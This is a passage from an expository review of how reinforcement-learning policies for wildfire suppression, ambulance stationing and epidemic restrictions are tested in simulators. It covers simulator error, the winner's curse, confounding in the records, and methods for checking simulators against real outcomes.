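These are worst cases, and a simulator's errors may partly cancel out, but an agency can't use the lemma to find out whether they do. Nobody knows δ for a real forest either. On a map with a million patches, δ would probably be close to 1, since no simulator gives the right probability to each exact pattern of burned patches. The simulator's totals, such as cost and burned area, may still be accurate. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) notes that methods for transferring a policy from a simulator to the real world assume a known limit on the simulator's error, which fire agencies don't have.

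### How an optimiser exploits a simulator's mistakes

An optimiser favours decisions that the simulator overrates, just as it does with a fitted model. A policy that makes a series of decisions can also lead to the situations where the simulator is most wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulated fires always stop at a certain road. Real fires cross it one time in ten and then do $50 million of damage. Under the current policy only 2 percent of fires reach the road, so the simulator underestimates the average damage by $100,000 per fire. A comparison with past fires would hardly reveal the error. But letting fires burn towards the road saves money in the simulator, so the optimiser produces a policy that does this. Under the new policy 60 percent of fires reach the road, and the simulator underestimates the damage by $3 million per fire.

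Robotics researchers have studied this problem because a policy that exploits a flaw in a simulator can break a real robot. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *simulation optimisation bias* as

bias = E[highest score in the simulations] − highest true average score

They show that the bias, a form of the winner's curse, is never negative, even if the simulator's settings are right on average.

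They address this by training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction and other settings. The algorithm estimates how much better another policy could do in a set of these versions and stops training once that difference is small. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training.

A fire agency could vary the speed of spread, the moisture of the fuel and the effectiveness of crews in the simulator used to train the policy. This protects only against errors in the conditions the agency varies, and only within the ranges it chooses. For example, if fires stop at roads in every version of the simulator, the policy will still rely on roads to stop them.

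Evaluators can also change a suspicious rule and train again. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents FLARE, a simulator in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire together. Under its standard rules, ground crews can put out a burning square without using up any water. In an illustrative fire chosen in advance, crews trained with the study's best method used this tactic heavily. Moghaddasi then made crews carry and refill their water, and the method still beat the standard one in all eight pairs of training runs. Its advantage therefore didn't depend on unlimited water, although the crews' tactics may have.

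### A hundred years of fires in the Deschutes forest

In the Deschutes study, simulating a century of decisions to suppress fires or let them burn took up to seven hours. Scoring 100 policies on 30 simulated centuries each could therefore have taken 21,000 hours, or about 2.4 years, on one machine.

McGregor and colleagues instead built a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation of the slow simulator. They first ran the slow simulator for one century under each of 360 simple policies, which considered only the dryness of the fuel and the date. They stored the results, and the surrogate pieces together a new century from them:

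1. It finds the stored landscape from the same year that is most similar to the current one, based on seven summary measures such as tree height and the amount of heavy fuel.
2. It takes the fire and weather stored with that landscape and applies the new policy to them.
3. It looks up what the slow simulator produced for that choice, moves to the resulting landscape, and repeats the process for the next fire.

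The weather doesn't have to match, because fighting a fire doesn't affect later weather. This makes it much easier to find a similar landscape.

McGregor and colleagues simulated both choices at every fire, suppressing it and letting it burn, so the database includes the outcome of each. This avoids confounding again, in a way that real records can't because they include only the choice that was made. Suppose the database had stored only the choices of the 360 policies, and those policies had mostly suppressed fires in dry weather. A search for fires that were left to burn would then find mostly damp days, and letting fires burn would look safer than it is.

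Tests on three policies compared the surrogate's median results with those of the slow simulator for 20 quantities, such as burned area and firefighting costs. The surrogate was accurate for a policy like the 360 in the database, but so were centuries picked at random from the database. In a harder test, with a policy that suppressed every fire in the northern half of the map and none in the southern half, the surrogate did badly with a small database and much better with a large one. The tests involved only one policy of each type, and they provide little evidence about rare disasters, which hardly affect a median.

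#### Four sets of interests

The optimiser adjusted 14 cut-off points in the policy. In each round it tried ten new combinations, five that looked promising and five chosen at random. The researchers ran the optimiser with four reward functions, each roughly approximating what one group might want.

| Reward function | What it counts | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Outcomes such as the restoration target, for a decision maker who doesn't pay for firefighting | Let most fires burn |
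| Timber | Timber harvest and the cost of protecting it | Let most fires burn |
| Home owners | Smoky days and how well the forest suits hikers and campers | Suppress about 80 percent of fires |
| Composite | All the costs and revenues, with equal weight | Very similar to politics and timber |

The home owners' policy is a compromise between smoke and scenery. Suppressing every fire would reduce smoke, but occasional fires clear the undergrowth and leave the open stands of old pine that hikers prefer. The formula includes smoke and scenery but has no term for burned houses, so the policy is not good evidence of what people living near the forest would choose.

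The timber result is more surprising, since McGregor and colleagues say one would generally expect suppression to increase the harvest. In the simulator, the harvest is often high after a fire because of how the logging scheduler responds to the age, size and species of the trees. This may reflect how real forestry rules work, or the optimiser may have found a quirk in the scheduler. The study didn't test which explanation is right, and a timber company would want to know before it supported letting fires burn.

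#### Checking the surrogate

The researchers then ran each optimised policy at least 50 times in the slow simulator. The surrogate's estimates were too high for all four policies. McGregor and colleagues had expected this, because the winner's curse affects any optimiser that compares noisy scores.

Each score was an average of 30 surrogate runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that average is about 18 percent of the standard deviation between runs. The highest score among 100 equally good policies would then be too high by about 46 percent of the standard deviation between runs.

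The researchers still considered the estimates valid, because each fell within the middle half of the slow simulator's results. This test is lenient because the middle half reflects how much single centuries vary, and an average of 50 centuries varies only about a seventh as much. If the results follow a bell curve, an estimate could be almost five standard errors too high and still pass.

The 50 runs also seldom showed which policy was best. Only the home owners' policy was clearly better than the alternatives, which included suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn. To see why, suppose the total reward varies between centuries with a standard deviation of $100 million. The difference between two policies' averages then has a standard error of

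$100 million × √(2/50) = $20 million

A difference between policies of less than about $40 million could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to $5 million would take 800 runs, or up to 5,600 hours of computing, for each policy.

Giving both policies the same lightning and weather also reduces the noise, and takes less computation, because favorable conditions then help both. In FLARE, Moghaddasi measured the effect of single actions over one step. When the simulations with and without the action had different random events, the variance was 934 times as large as when they shared them. The benefit would be smaller over a century because the two forests would gradually diverge.

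Even a perfect match between the surrogate and the slow simulator wouldn't show that either resembles the real forest. The same limit applies when newer fast models are tested against other simulators. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) checks a learned model's three-hour forecasts against those of WRF-SFIRE, the simulator it imitates. *Fire spread simulations using Cell2Fire on synthetic and real landscapes* reports an average agreement score of 0.92 out of 1 for a fast simulator in a California landscape, but it compares the simulator with FARSITE, another simulator, not with a real fire.

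### How well simulated fires match real ones

California's state fire agency chose a simulator called Wildfire Analyst Enterprise to assess new fires. Cardil, in *Performance of operational fire spread models in California*, compared its predictions with the observed speed of 1,853 real fires between 2019 and 2021, covering up to the first eight hours of each fire. Nobody adjusted the simulations by hand.

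On average, the predicted speed of a fire was off by 47 percent. The error was 26 percent in shrubs, 38 percent in grass and about 67 percent in timber, where the simulated fires usually spread too slowly. Fires in timber were also the fastest on average, at 0.66 kilometres an hour.

Errors in speed lead to larger errors in area. If a simulated fire spreads at a third of the true speed and keeps the same shape, it covers only a ninth of the true area after the same time. The Deschutes simulator also uses Rothermel's formula in a forest, so it may also underestimate how fast fires spread. It would then understate both the smoke from letting fires burn and the undergrowth those fires clear, so the error could bias the policy either toward or against letting fires burn.

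Fuel type contributed most to the bias, followed by wind. The simulator tended to overestimate how fast fires spread in strong winds and underestimate it in light ones. Its fuel map came from a program that classified vegetation correctly about 90 percent of the time, so some of the error came from the map rather than the spread formulas.

Cardil concludes that the models are accurate enough to help assess new fires as they happen. Several of the study's authors work for Technosylva, the company behind the simulator. Even if the models are accurate enough for that, an analyst following a real fire can correct a bad forecast a few hours later, which isn't possible when simulating a century of fires.

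Simulators seem to do better at predicting where fires will burn over a whole year. *Benchmarking performance of annual burn probability modeling against subsequent wildfire activity* compared FSim's maps with California's fires from 2020 to 2023. Between 57 and 80 percent of the burned area was in the 20 percent of the map that FSim had rated most likely to burn. An uninformative map would have captured about 20 percent. These predictions are useful for deciding where to clear fuel, but the comparison doesn't test what would happen if crews stopped fighting some of the fires.

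### Which fires are left to study

Firefighting makes simulators harder to test because a spread model predicts how far a fire would go on its own, and crews usually stop it earlier. *A near real-time web-system for predicting fire spread across the Cerrado biome*, a study from Brazil, therefore tested its model only on fires that brigades had not brought under control. Otherwise, the model would have seemed to overestimate spread whenever a brigade succeeded. The test used only six fires from a 15-year period.

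Tuning a simulator to fires that escaped control creates a different problem, because extreme weather is overrepresented among them. Suppose 90 of 100 fires start in mild weather and 10 in extreme weather, and crews quickly stop 95 percent of the mild-weather fires and 30 percent of the extreme-weather ones. About 4.5 mild-weather fires and 7 extreme-weather fires escape, so extreme weather accounts for 10 percent of all fires but 61 percent of those that escape. A simulator tuned to the escaped fires could make an ordinary fire look too dangerous to leave alone.

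The California study excluded fires that lasted less than an hour, so it probably missed many that crews put out quickly. It also used fires that crews may have slowed during the first eight hours. If they did, the simulator's tendency to underestimate speed would be even stronger for fires that nobody fights.

Suppression also changes the forest. Cardil notes that dead fuel has built up in large areas of California's forests since 2010, partly because crews have been so successful at putting out fires. Logging practices and insects have also contributed. A simulator that matched the fires of 2010 may therefore mispredict fires on the same hillside today.

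### What recent learned policies were tested on

Recent RL studies of firefighting test policies in simulators that are usually much simpler than the Deschutes one. Çakır and colleagues used the JaxWildfire simulator to train a policy for a single air tanker on an artificial 20-by-20 grid with fixed wind. The policy learned to put out the fire, but they didn't compare it with any other policy. They also adjusted the simulator to match one real fire from 2020, with slightly better results than an existing program. However, the simulator leaves out humidity and temperature, and they didn't train the policy on that fire's landscape.

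FireCastRL, the system in *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression*, uses real maps of terrain and vegetation. Its simulator is adapted from one by the Concord Consortium, an educational organisation. In the paper's comparison, 1,529 squares burned under the learned helicopter policy and 4,931 under a simple rule. The rule dropped water without observing where the fire was, so beating it is weak evidence that the policy would help a trained pilot.

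*Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025) uses a more realistic event, the Palisades fire of January 2025 near Los Angeles. The learned policy directs two large air tankers, but it is given perfect information about the fire and the aircraft, while real commanders have to act on late and incomplete reports.

FLARE allows a more careful test of training methods. When several units fight a fire together, the training algorithm has to identify which actions helped. FLARE can replay any moment without one unit's water drop or firebreak, keeping the random events the same. Moghaddasi used the difference between the two outcomes as that unit's reward. On 30 new simulated fires, a score for burning across the map was 20.9 percent with this method, compared with 26.6 percent when every unit received the same reward.

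The usual alternative is to train a model that estimates each action's contribution. Moghaddasi examined four such models. They predicted the team's total result well, explaining more than 90 percent of its variation, but their estimates of what single actions contributed were 9 to 42 times too large. An agency therefore can't conclude that a policy will choose the right crew just because its forecasts of total damage are accurate. The replays were too noisy to show whether the models at least ranked the actions correctly. Moghaddasi warns that the results "should not guide real suppression operations".

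Testing a policy on new simulated fires can show that it hasn't merely memorised its training fires. But the same program generates both sets of fires, so a policy that exploits a mistake in the program will exploit it in the new fires too.

The evidence is somewhat better for ambulances. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing*, Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that decides where free ambulances should wait for the next call. For Nashville, it assigned 26 responders among 36 waiting places. The researchers generated 60 sequences of emergencies from the city's historical pattern, each lasting 11 days with about 1,900 incidents, then trained the policy on 50 and tested it on the other 10.

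The learned policy made each decision in 0.22 seconds, compared with about three minutes for the best earlier method, which searched through simulated futures. It also reduced the average response time by 5 seconds with the city divided into five regions and by 13 seconds with seven. The average response took about 4.8 minutes, so these reductions are roughly 2 to 5 percent.

Ambulance dispatch is easier to simulate than fires. Emergencies are frequent, travel times are easy to measure, and moving an ambulance doesn't affect where the next person falls ill. But in this simulator, every patient takes exactly 20 minutes to treat. In reality a few long cases can leave a district without an ambulance, and a gain of 5 seconds might disappear under a more realistic assumption. For Seattle, the researchers used public records of traffic collisions and had to assume the number of responders. The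 gain in decision speed doesn't depend on these assumptions.

*OPTIC-ER* (2025), which presents a dispatch system for underserved African communities, gives weaker evidence. It reports that response times fell by more than 35 percent, but compares this with a simple rule's rate of picking the best facility, which was 63 percent. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show how much faster the learned policy was than the rule. The 35 percent figure also comes from the simulation used for training, although the researchers ran a separate test on new incidents.

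Ambulance policies are also much easier to check in practice. Nashville's simulated sequences average about 170 incidents a day, so a city of that size could alternate weekly between two waiting plans and compare real response times.

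## Epidemic policies learned in simulators, and how simulators can be tested

A country can't compare two lockdown policies by alternating between them weekly, as a city can with ambulance plans, because infections from one week carry over into the next. Researchers therefore train epidemic policies in simulators, which have to represent people's behaviour as well as the disease.

### Two kinds of epidemic simulator

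A *compartment model* sorts the population into groups and calculates how many people move between them each day. The standard version, SEIR, has four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered. Its central formula is

new infections per day = βSI / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number of infectious people, N is the population and β (beta) is the transmission rate. In a population of 1 million with 900,000 susceptible and 1,000 infectious people, a rate of 0.3 produces 270 new infections a day. In most of these models, all a lockdown does is lower β. With a rate of 0.1, there would be 90.

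The *reproduction number* R is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

Compartment models are fast and easy to understand, but many assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, as *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) points out. An *agent-based model* avoids this assumption by simulating individuals. *Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who spend eight hours a day at home, 12 at work or school, and four either shopping or at home. Each simulated person decides whether to wear a mask, get vaccinated and go shopping, while an RL policymaker sets the rules using inaccurate counts of infections.

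Arango and Pelov (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of how an RL controller learns in a compartment model. Their imaginary region has 20 million people, and each simulated day goes as follows:

1. The controller observes the number of infectious people.
2. It chooses between opening the region and locking it down. A lockdown sets R to 0.7, and opening sets it to a higher value, such as 1.5.
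3. The simulator calculates how many people are in each group the next day.
4. The controller loses points if it chose a lockdown, and loses more if patients exceed the limit on intensive-care beds by over 5 percent.
5. It updates its estimate of how good that choice is with that number of infections.

After many simulated epidemics, the controller has learned when to switch. Unlike in a real epidemic, it receives the exact number of infectious people, and R changes as soon as it gives an order.

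### Controllers that outperformed the English record

*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic study. It uses a compartment model fitted to the daily number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care in England. The model has 14 groups, including several for vaccinated people, and four levels of restriction, from none to full lockdown. Each level has its own transmission rate, estimated from the intensive-care counts.

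The controllers took over in August 2020 and chose a level of restriction every ten days for 300 days. Before each choice, they updated their estimates of the four transmission rates using the latest counts, then ran the model 100 days ahead. One controller searched for three cut-offs in the number of intensive-care patients at which to tighten restrictions. The other used Q-learning, an RL method that fills in a table with the estimated value of each action in each situation.

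Both controllers tried to minimise a daily cost:

cost = patients in intensive care + w × cost of restrictions

On the tenth consecutive day of full lockdown, the penalty for restrictions is 800 × 10 = 8,000. With w = 0.2, the lowest of the three weights the researchers tried, that day of lockdown counts as much as 1,600 patients in intensive care.

Iannucci and colleagues report that both controllers led to substantially fewer patients in intensive care than the government's actual decisions did. They conclude that the government would have done better to intervene slightly earlier and to relax strict measures somewhat earlier. A policy that chose at random did badly, so the task was not trivial.

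The simulator was essential to this result. Ordinary Q-learning, tested without simulated practice, updated its table once every ten days. It made only 30 updates to a table with 800 entries, and intensive-care numbers peaked higher than they had in reality.

### Why the comparison can't settle the matter

The researchers estimated what would have happened under the controllers' decisions by generating new intensive-care counts from the same compartment model, this time fitted to the whole record. The simulated epidemic therefore followed the same equations that the controllers used for planning. The controllers had to learn the four transmission rates, but their model otherwise matched the simulated epidemic.

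The researchers checked the model on the same 300 days they had fitted it to. When they gave it the government's actual restrictions, the simulated curve followed the real one closely. This shows that the equations can reproduce what happened, but it gives little reason to trust them about what would have happened under other restrictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R was 1.4 under mild restrictions in the autumn and fell to 0.8 during a winter lockdown. Two models reproduce this record exactly. One attributes the whole fall to the lockdown, and the other attributes half of it to people staying at home because they had heard that hospitals were full.

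Now suppose a controller orders the lockdown a month earlier, while hospitals are still quiet. In the first model, R drops to 0.8, and 1,000 daily infections fall to about 260 after six rounds of infection. In the second model, R drops only to 1.1, and daily infections rise to about 1,770, compared with roughly 7,500 without the early lockdown. If the second model is right, a ministry that trusted the first and lifted the lockdown early would face a growing epidemic.

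The same difficulty arises with anything else that changed over the 300 days. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists growing immunity, new variants and the seasons among the reasons why the effects of restrictions are hard to interpret over long periods. Iannucci's model accounts for immunity but has only one transmission rate for each level of restriction. When the more infectious Alpha variant spread in England that winter, the model could fit the faster transmission only by lowering its estimate of how well the restrictions then in force worked.

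Intensive-care counts are also a poor guide to how many people have caught the disease. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, varied four uncertain assumptions in an epidemic simulator. Several combinations gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people.

The English model seems to be an extreme case. According to its published parameters, an infectious person who hasn't been vaccinated has a 9.5 percent chance each day of entering intensive care and a 9.2 percent chance of recovering. About half of all infected people would then need intensive care, which is far too many. Unless the published figure is a misprint, the model can match real intensive-care counts only if it has far too few infections, so hardly anyone in it becomes immune by catching the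 disease. Checking the model against intensive-care data would not reveal this problem, because it fits those data closely.

The controllers also used some information that officials lacked. The researchers tuned the speed at which infections progress using data up to December 2020, four months after the controllers took over, and the algorithm's inputs include the full record of vaccinations. The government was not trying to minimise the researchers' cost formula, and Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of formula helped the controllers. They say they don't mean the result as a criticism of the decisions made at the time.

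### Two more comparisons with governments

*A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations* (Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) trained an RL agent on data from 186 countries, then simulated the agent's choices and the governments' choices from the same starting points. After 100 simulated weeks, the agent's score was about 12.5 percent of the population, compared with 9.5 percent for governments. The agent suspended flights about 98 percent of the time, usually along with restrictions on gatherings, and never chose a nationwide lockdown.

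The agent never chose a lockdown, which is odd because the score does not penalize restrictions. If lockdowns reduced infections in the model, the agent should have used them at least occasionally. Confounding is a likely explanation. Governments introduced restrictions in response to case numbers, as the review *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* notes, so lockdowns in the data tend to coincide with bad outbreaks.

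The score may also be misleading. A policy gains 2 points when infections fall by one, loses 1 for each death and gains 1 for each recovery. If "infections" means people currently infected, a policy loses 2 points when someone catches the disease and gains 3 when they recover, so it scores higher the more people catch the disease and survive. If "infections" means all cases so far, the total could hardly be positive, since recoveries can't outnumber cases. The positive scores therefore suggest the first reading, in which case the agent's lead isn't good evidence that it protected more people. Abdollahi and colleagues do say that their findings apply only within a stylised model.

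In *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), a large language model proposes restrictions, and a neural network trained on epidemic data predicts their effects. On data from the Omicron wave in the United States, the proposals reduced predicted hospitalisations over eight weeks by 59 percent compared with the states' actual policies. The best competing method, which used reinforcement learning, reduced them by 37.5 percent.

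The network that guided these choices also scored them. Memon and colleagues recognised that this could reward policies for exploiting the network's mistakes, so they ran a further check on a second dataset, generated by a compartment simulator. In that simulator, six policies they had scored with the network reduced hospitalisations by 0.97 to 1.16 times the predicted amount, and the ranking of the policies stayed the same.

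This is good evidence that the policies weren't merely exploiting errors in the network. But the network was trained on that simulator's output, so the check can't show whether the network or the simulator behaves like a real epidemic. The 59 percent figure comes from real US data, for which no such check is possible.

### How much the results depend on the model

In March 2020, CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, helped persuade the UK government to adopt a suppression strategy against the virus. It simulates people who meet at home, school, university and work. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, found that the model has 940 input parameters. They examined 60 of these with help from the Imperial team, then varied the 19 that seemed to matter most, using 3,000 runs for each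 of two scenarios.

They measured how much the model magnifies uncertainty:

amplification = (σ/μ of the outputs) / (σ/μ of the inputs)

Here σ is the standard deviation, μ is the mean, and both ratios are averages. The amplification was about 3 in the scenario with stricter controls and 2 in the other, so 20 percent uncertainty in the inputs would produce about 60 and 40 percent uncertainty in predicted deaths, respectively.

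In the stricter scenario, schools and universities closed and social distancing began when new intensive-care cases reached 60 a week, and these measures ended when cases fell to 15 a week. Imperial's original report predicted 8,700 deaths for this scenario. When uncertainty in the inputs was included, the average prediction was almost twice as high, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high.

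The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in predicted deaths came from each parameter:

share due to parameter i = variance due to parameter i alone / total variance

Three parameters together accounted for about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contacts. Two of the three describe how well restrictions work, so the model was most sensitive to the assumptions that matter most when comparing policies.

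Even with this uncertainty included, the predictions didn't capture the UK's actual deaths well in either scenario. Edeling and colleagues point out that the Imperial team never claimed they would. The report's main conclusions were that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and neither depends on an exact death toll. A learned policy that chooses between similar levels of restriction needs much more precise predictions.

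Simulators need estimates of the effects of restrictions, and estimates from past data also depend on the model used. *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) compared three models using data from 14 European countries. One explained the epidemic by restrictions, another by how much people moved around, and the third by both. The estimated effects varied greatly between the models. If people had already started staying home before an order, a model that includes only restrictions may attribute the whole decline in infections to the order.

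Other researchers have found more stable estimates. *How Robust Are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Against COVID-19?* tested two leading models and six variants. Models that allowed for random variation in transmission performed relatively well, and their estimates held up when the researchers changed the data and the assumptions about the disease.

A study of Europe's second wave, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, tested its estimates under 86 sets of conditions, on the grounds that estimates too sensitive to a model's assumptions shouldn't guide policy. It estimated that night-time curfews reduced transmission by 13 percent, with an interval from 6 to 20 percent, but warned that a curfew may do less where gatherings are already illegal. If a controller combines restrictions in new ways, some may therefore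 work less well than they did in the past.

Simulator builders often have little evidence about the size of an intervention's effect. A review of UK evidence, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, found that many modelling studies gave no numerical effects with confidence intervals. Some builders assume an effect. In one RL study that Liu and colleagues describe, the researchers set the strictest level of restriction to cut movement by 75 percent.

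### How people respond to the disease and the policy

*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to US data and got quite different results. Methods without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of restrictions, because people were also becoming more cautious without being ordered to.

In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) added a small behavioural response to a compartment model, which delayed the epidemic's peak by up to 50 percent.

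This is a particular problem for learned policies, because a new policy changes the conditions that shaped people's past behaviour. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships in past data may not hold after a policy changes, because people adapt. If a controller keeps hospitals half empty, for example, people have less reason to be careful, and its next lockdown may achieve less than past lockdowns did. If people know that shops will close when 1,000 patients are in intensive care, they may rush to the shops when the number reaches 950.

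The cost formula in the English study could make this worse. The daily cost of a lockdown rises the longer it lasts, then resets after a break. Before weighting, 20 consecutive days of full lockdown cost 168,000, while two ten-day lockdowns with a break between them cost 88,000. The formula rewards repeated short lockdowns, but the English record contains few lockdowns, so it offers little evidence of whether people would comply with a fourth or fifth as well as they did with the first.

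Agent-based models such as Venugopalan's can include responses like these. However, the simulated people pursue goals that the programmers gave them, so the model's accuracy depends on how realistic those goals are. An analyst still has to check whether real people behave the same way.

### Predicting what the simulator has not seen

The most basic test is to fit a simulator to records up to a given date and compare its predictions with what happened next. In the English case, an analyst could fit the model to data up to the end of October 2020, enter the restrictions the government later imposed, and predict intensive-care numbers until June 2021. This could rule out a model that matches the past only because it has enough adjustable parameters.

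Testing on held-out periods can't rule out a wrong explanation that predicts well under current policy. In the invented example, both models would predict well as long as lockdowns still followed whenever hospitals were full. A harder test also holds out places or policies. *How Robust Are the Estimated Effects* tested models on countries they hadn't seen, and Memon and colleagues held out some states and some interventions.

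On the held-out US data, the EpiWorld network's error in predicting the peak was about 8 percent smaller than that of EARTH, a rival neural network that also took account of restrictions, but its average error was slightly larger. A compartment model called epidemia predicted the peak better than either, with an error about a quarter smaller than EpiWorld's. EpiWorld's 95 percent intervals, calculated from the differences between five trained versions of the network, contained only about 68 percent of the actual outcomes. These differences were still useful as a warning, because they tended to be largest where the forecasts were worst.

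Held-out data lose their value if researchers keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Registering a forecast in advance prevents this. The researchers publish the model, its settings and its predictions before the outcome is known, so they can't tune the model to the result or quietly drop the forecasts that failed.

A forecast of a policy's effects can be checked only if that policy is used, though. If a team predicts 2,000 hospital patients with schools open and 1,200 with schools closed, nobody can check both numbers for the same outbreak. The UK's deaths, for example, turned out much higher than in the stricter scenario of Imperial's report, published early in the pandemic. But the country didn't follow that scenario exactly, so the mismatch could be due to the model, the inputs or the difference in policy. A registered forecast is easier to score if it includes instructions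 for rerunning the model with the restrictions the government actually used.

### Scoring a policy in a different model

Testing a policy in a second model can reveal that it did well in the first only because of a mistake in that model. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares eight algorithm choices in only one model, of a small community, so its results can only show which choice does best in that model.

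The second model should differ from the first in ways that could change the result. For example, the controllers trained on the English data could be run in a model where people become more cautious as hospitals fill up. If early lockdowns followed by early relaxation still did better than the government's decisions, the conclusion would no longer depend on attributing the whole winter decline to the lockdown. If they did worse, officials would know to investigate how much of the decline the lockdown caused before using the policy.

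Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share data or assumptions. If two models both assume that a third lockdown works as well as the first, a policy that relies on this assumption will look good in both.

### Training on many plausible epidemics

An agency can also train the policy on many versions of the simulator, as Muratore and colleagues did for robots. For an epidemic, Edeling's results suggest varying the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before isolation and the time before people become infectious.

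The English controllers already used a limited form of this. Before each decision, they drew 25 sets of transmission rates consistent with the data so far and chose the option with the best average result. But an option with a good average can still do very badly under some of the sets. Suppose one policy has a loss of 100 under 24 of the sets and 2,000 under the other, while a second policy has a loss of 200 under all of them. The first has the lower average loss, 176, but a cautious ministry might well prefer the second.

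The range of versions may also be too narrow. Fitting a model to more data usually narrows the range of plausible parameters, even when the model's equations are wrong. After 300 days, all 25 versions may have similar estimates of how much a lockdown reduces transmission, but those estimates may include a decline that people's own caution caused. The English study also kept most other parameters fixed, including the implausible chance of entering intensive care.

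### Looking for contradictions in the records

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical test for *digital twins*, which are simulators that predict how a particular real-world process will respond to different actions (*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*). The test works even if the records leave out some reasons for past decisions. They call a twin correct if, for every series of actions, it gives the right probabilities for what would follow.

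Ordinary records, however many there are, can never prove that a digital twin is correct without further assumptions, because they don't show what would have happened if other actions had been taken. But they can sometimes prove that a twin is wrong.

The method builds on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 similar regions faced an outbreak and that weekly hospital admissions always lie between 0 and 100 per 100,000 people. Schools closed in 120 regions, where admissions averaged 30, and stayed open in the other 80. Nobody knows what closing schools would have done in those 80 regions, but the average there must be between 0 and 100. If schools had closed everywhere, the overall average would therefore be between

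(120 × 30 + 80 × 0) / 200 = 18 and (120 × 30 + 80 × 100) / 200 = 58

If the simulator predicts an average of 5 when schools close everywhere, it contradicts the records. Hidden reasons for closing schools can't account for the contradiction, because the calculation already allows for the most extreme possibilities. If the simulator predicts 25, it passes the test, but the true figure could still be 50.

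With 200 independent regions, allowing for chance lowers the bound from 18 to about 9 at 95 percent confidence, so the test still rejects a prediction of 5. With the same proportions in only 14 regions, the bound falls below zero, and the test can't reject any prediction for being too low.

The width of the range depends on how many regions took the action. Here 40 percent kept their schools open, so the range covers 40 percent of all possible values. For a series of decisions, few regions will have taken every step, and the range may become too wide to be useful. Cornish and colleagues reduce this problem by testing predictions for narrower situations. If nearly every region that closed its schools and then saw a surge in cases went on to close its restaurants, the range for what happens next is narrow, even though that series of events is rare overall. Cornish and colleagues proved that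 no method can produce narrower ranges than theirs without further assumptions.

The test has been applied to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. It is less suitable for epidemics because it assumes that the records are independent. The thousands of patients in a hospital database mostly don't affect one another, but neighbouring countries share travellers, variants and often policies. The test also can't disprove any prediction about what would have happened without a lockdown if every country in the data had one.

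### Checks that become possible after a policy is in use

Once an agency has adopted a policy, it can compare the simulator's predictions with the real results. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for two new policies for ordering retail stock. One was an RL policy that ran for a year in a randomised trial covering about 20,000 products. The simulator's predictions of total stock arriving at warehouses were off by about 13 percent for the RL policy and 12 percent for the other.

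Some details were much less accurate. In the first trial, real orders for individual products tended to be only about 70 percent as large as simulated orders, although simulated sales were close to real sales. Checking only the total would have missed this, just as a simulator can match intensive-care numbers and still have the wrong number of infections.

The simulator was useful despite these errors. Wang and colleagues trained one forecasting model on simulations of the new policy and another on real records from earlier policies. The model trained on simulations was more accurate in both deployments, and the difference was larger where the new policy seemed to depart further from past practice. An imperfect simulator can therefore be more useful for forecasting under a new policy than real data from old ones.

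A health agency could collect similar evidence if, before each change in restrictions, it saved the simulator's predictions of how much people will move around, how many will be infected and how many will need a hospital bed. It would learn far more slowly than a retailer, because a national order provides one result at a time instead of 20,000.

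## Choosing what the policy should maximise

Suppose a health ministry had a simulator that predicted epidemics perfectly. Under policy A there would be 100 deaths and 10 weeks of lockdown, and under policy B 160 deaths and 4 weeks. The ministry still couldn't rank the two without deciding how bad a week of lockdown is compared with a death. If a week counts as much as w deaths, the losses are

A: 100 + 10w

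B: 160 + 4w

A has the lower loss at w = 5 (150 compared with 180), and B has the lower loss at w = 15 (220 compared with 250). The ranking reverses at w = 10.

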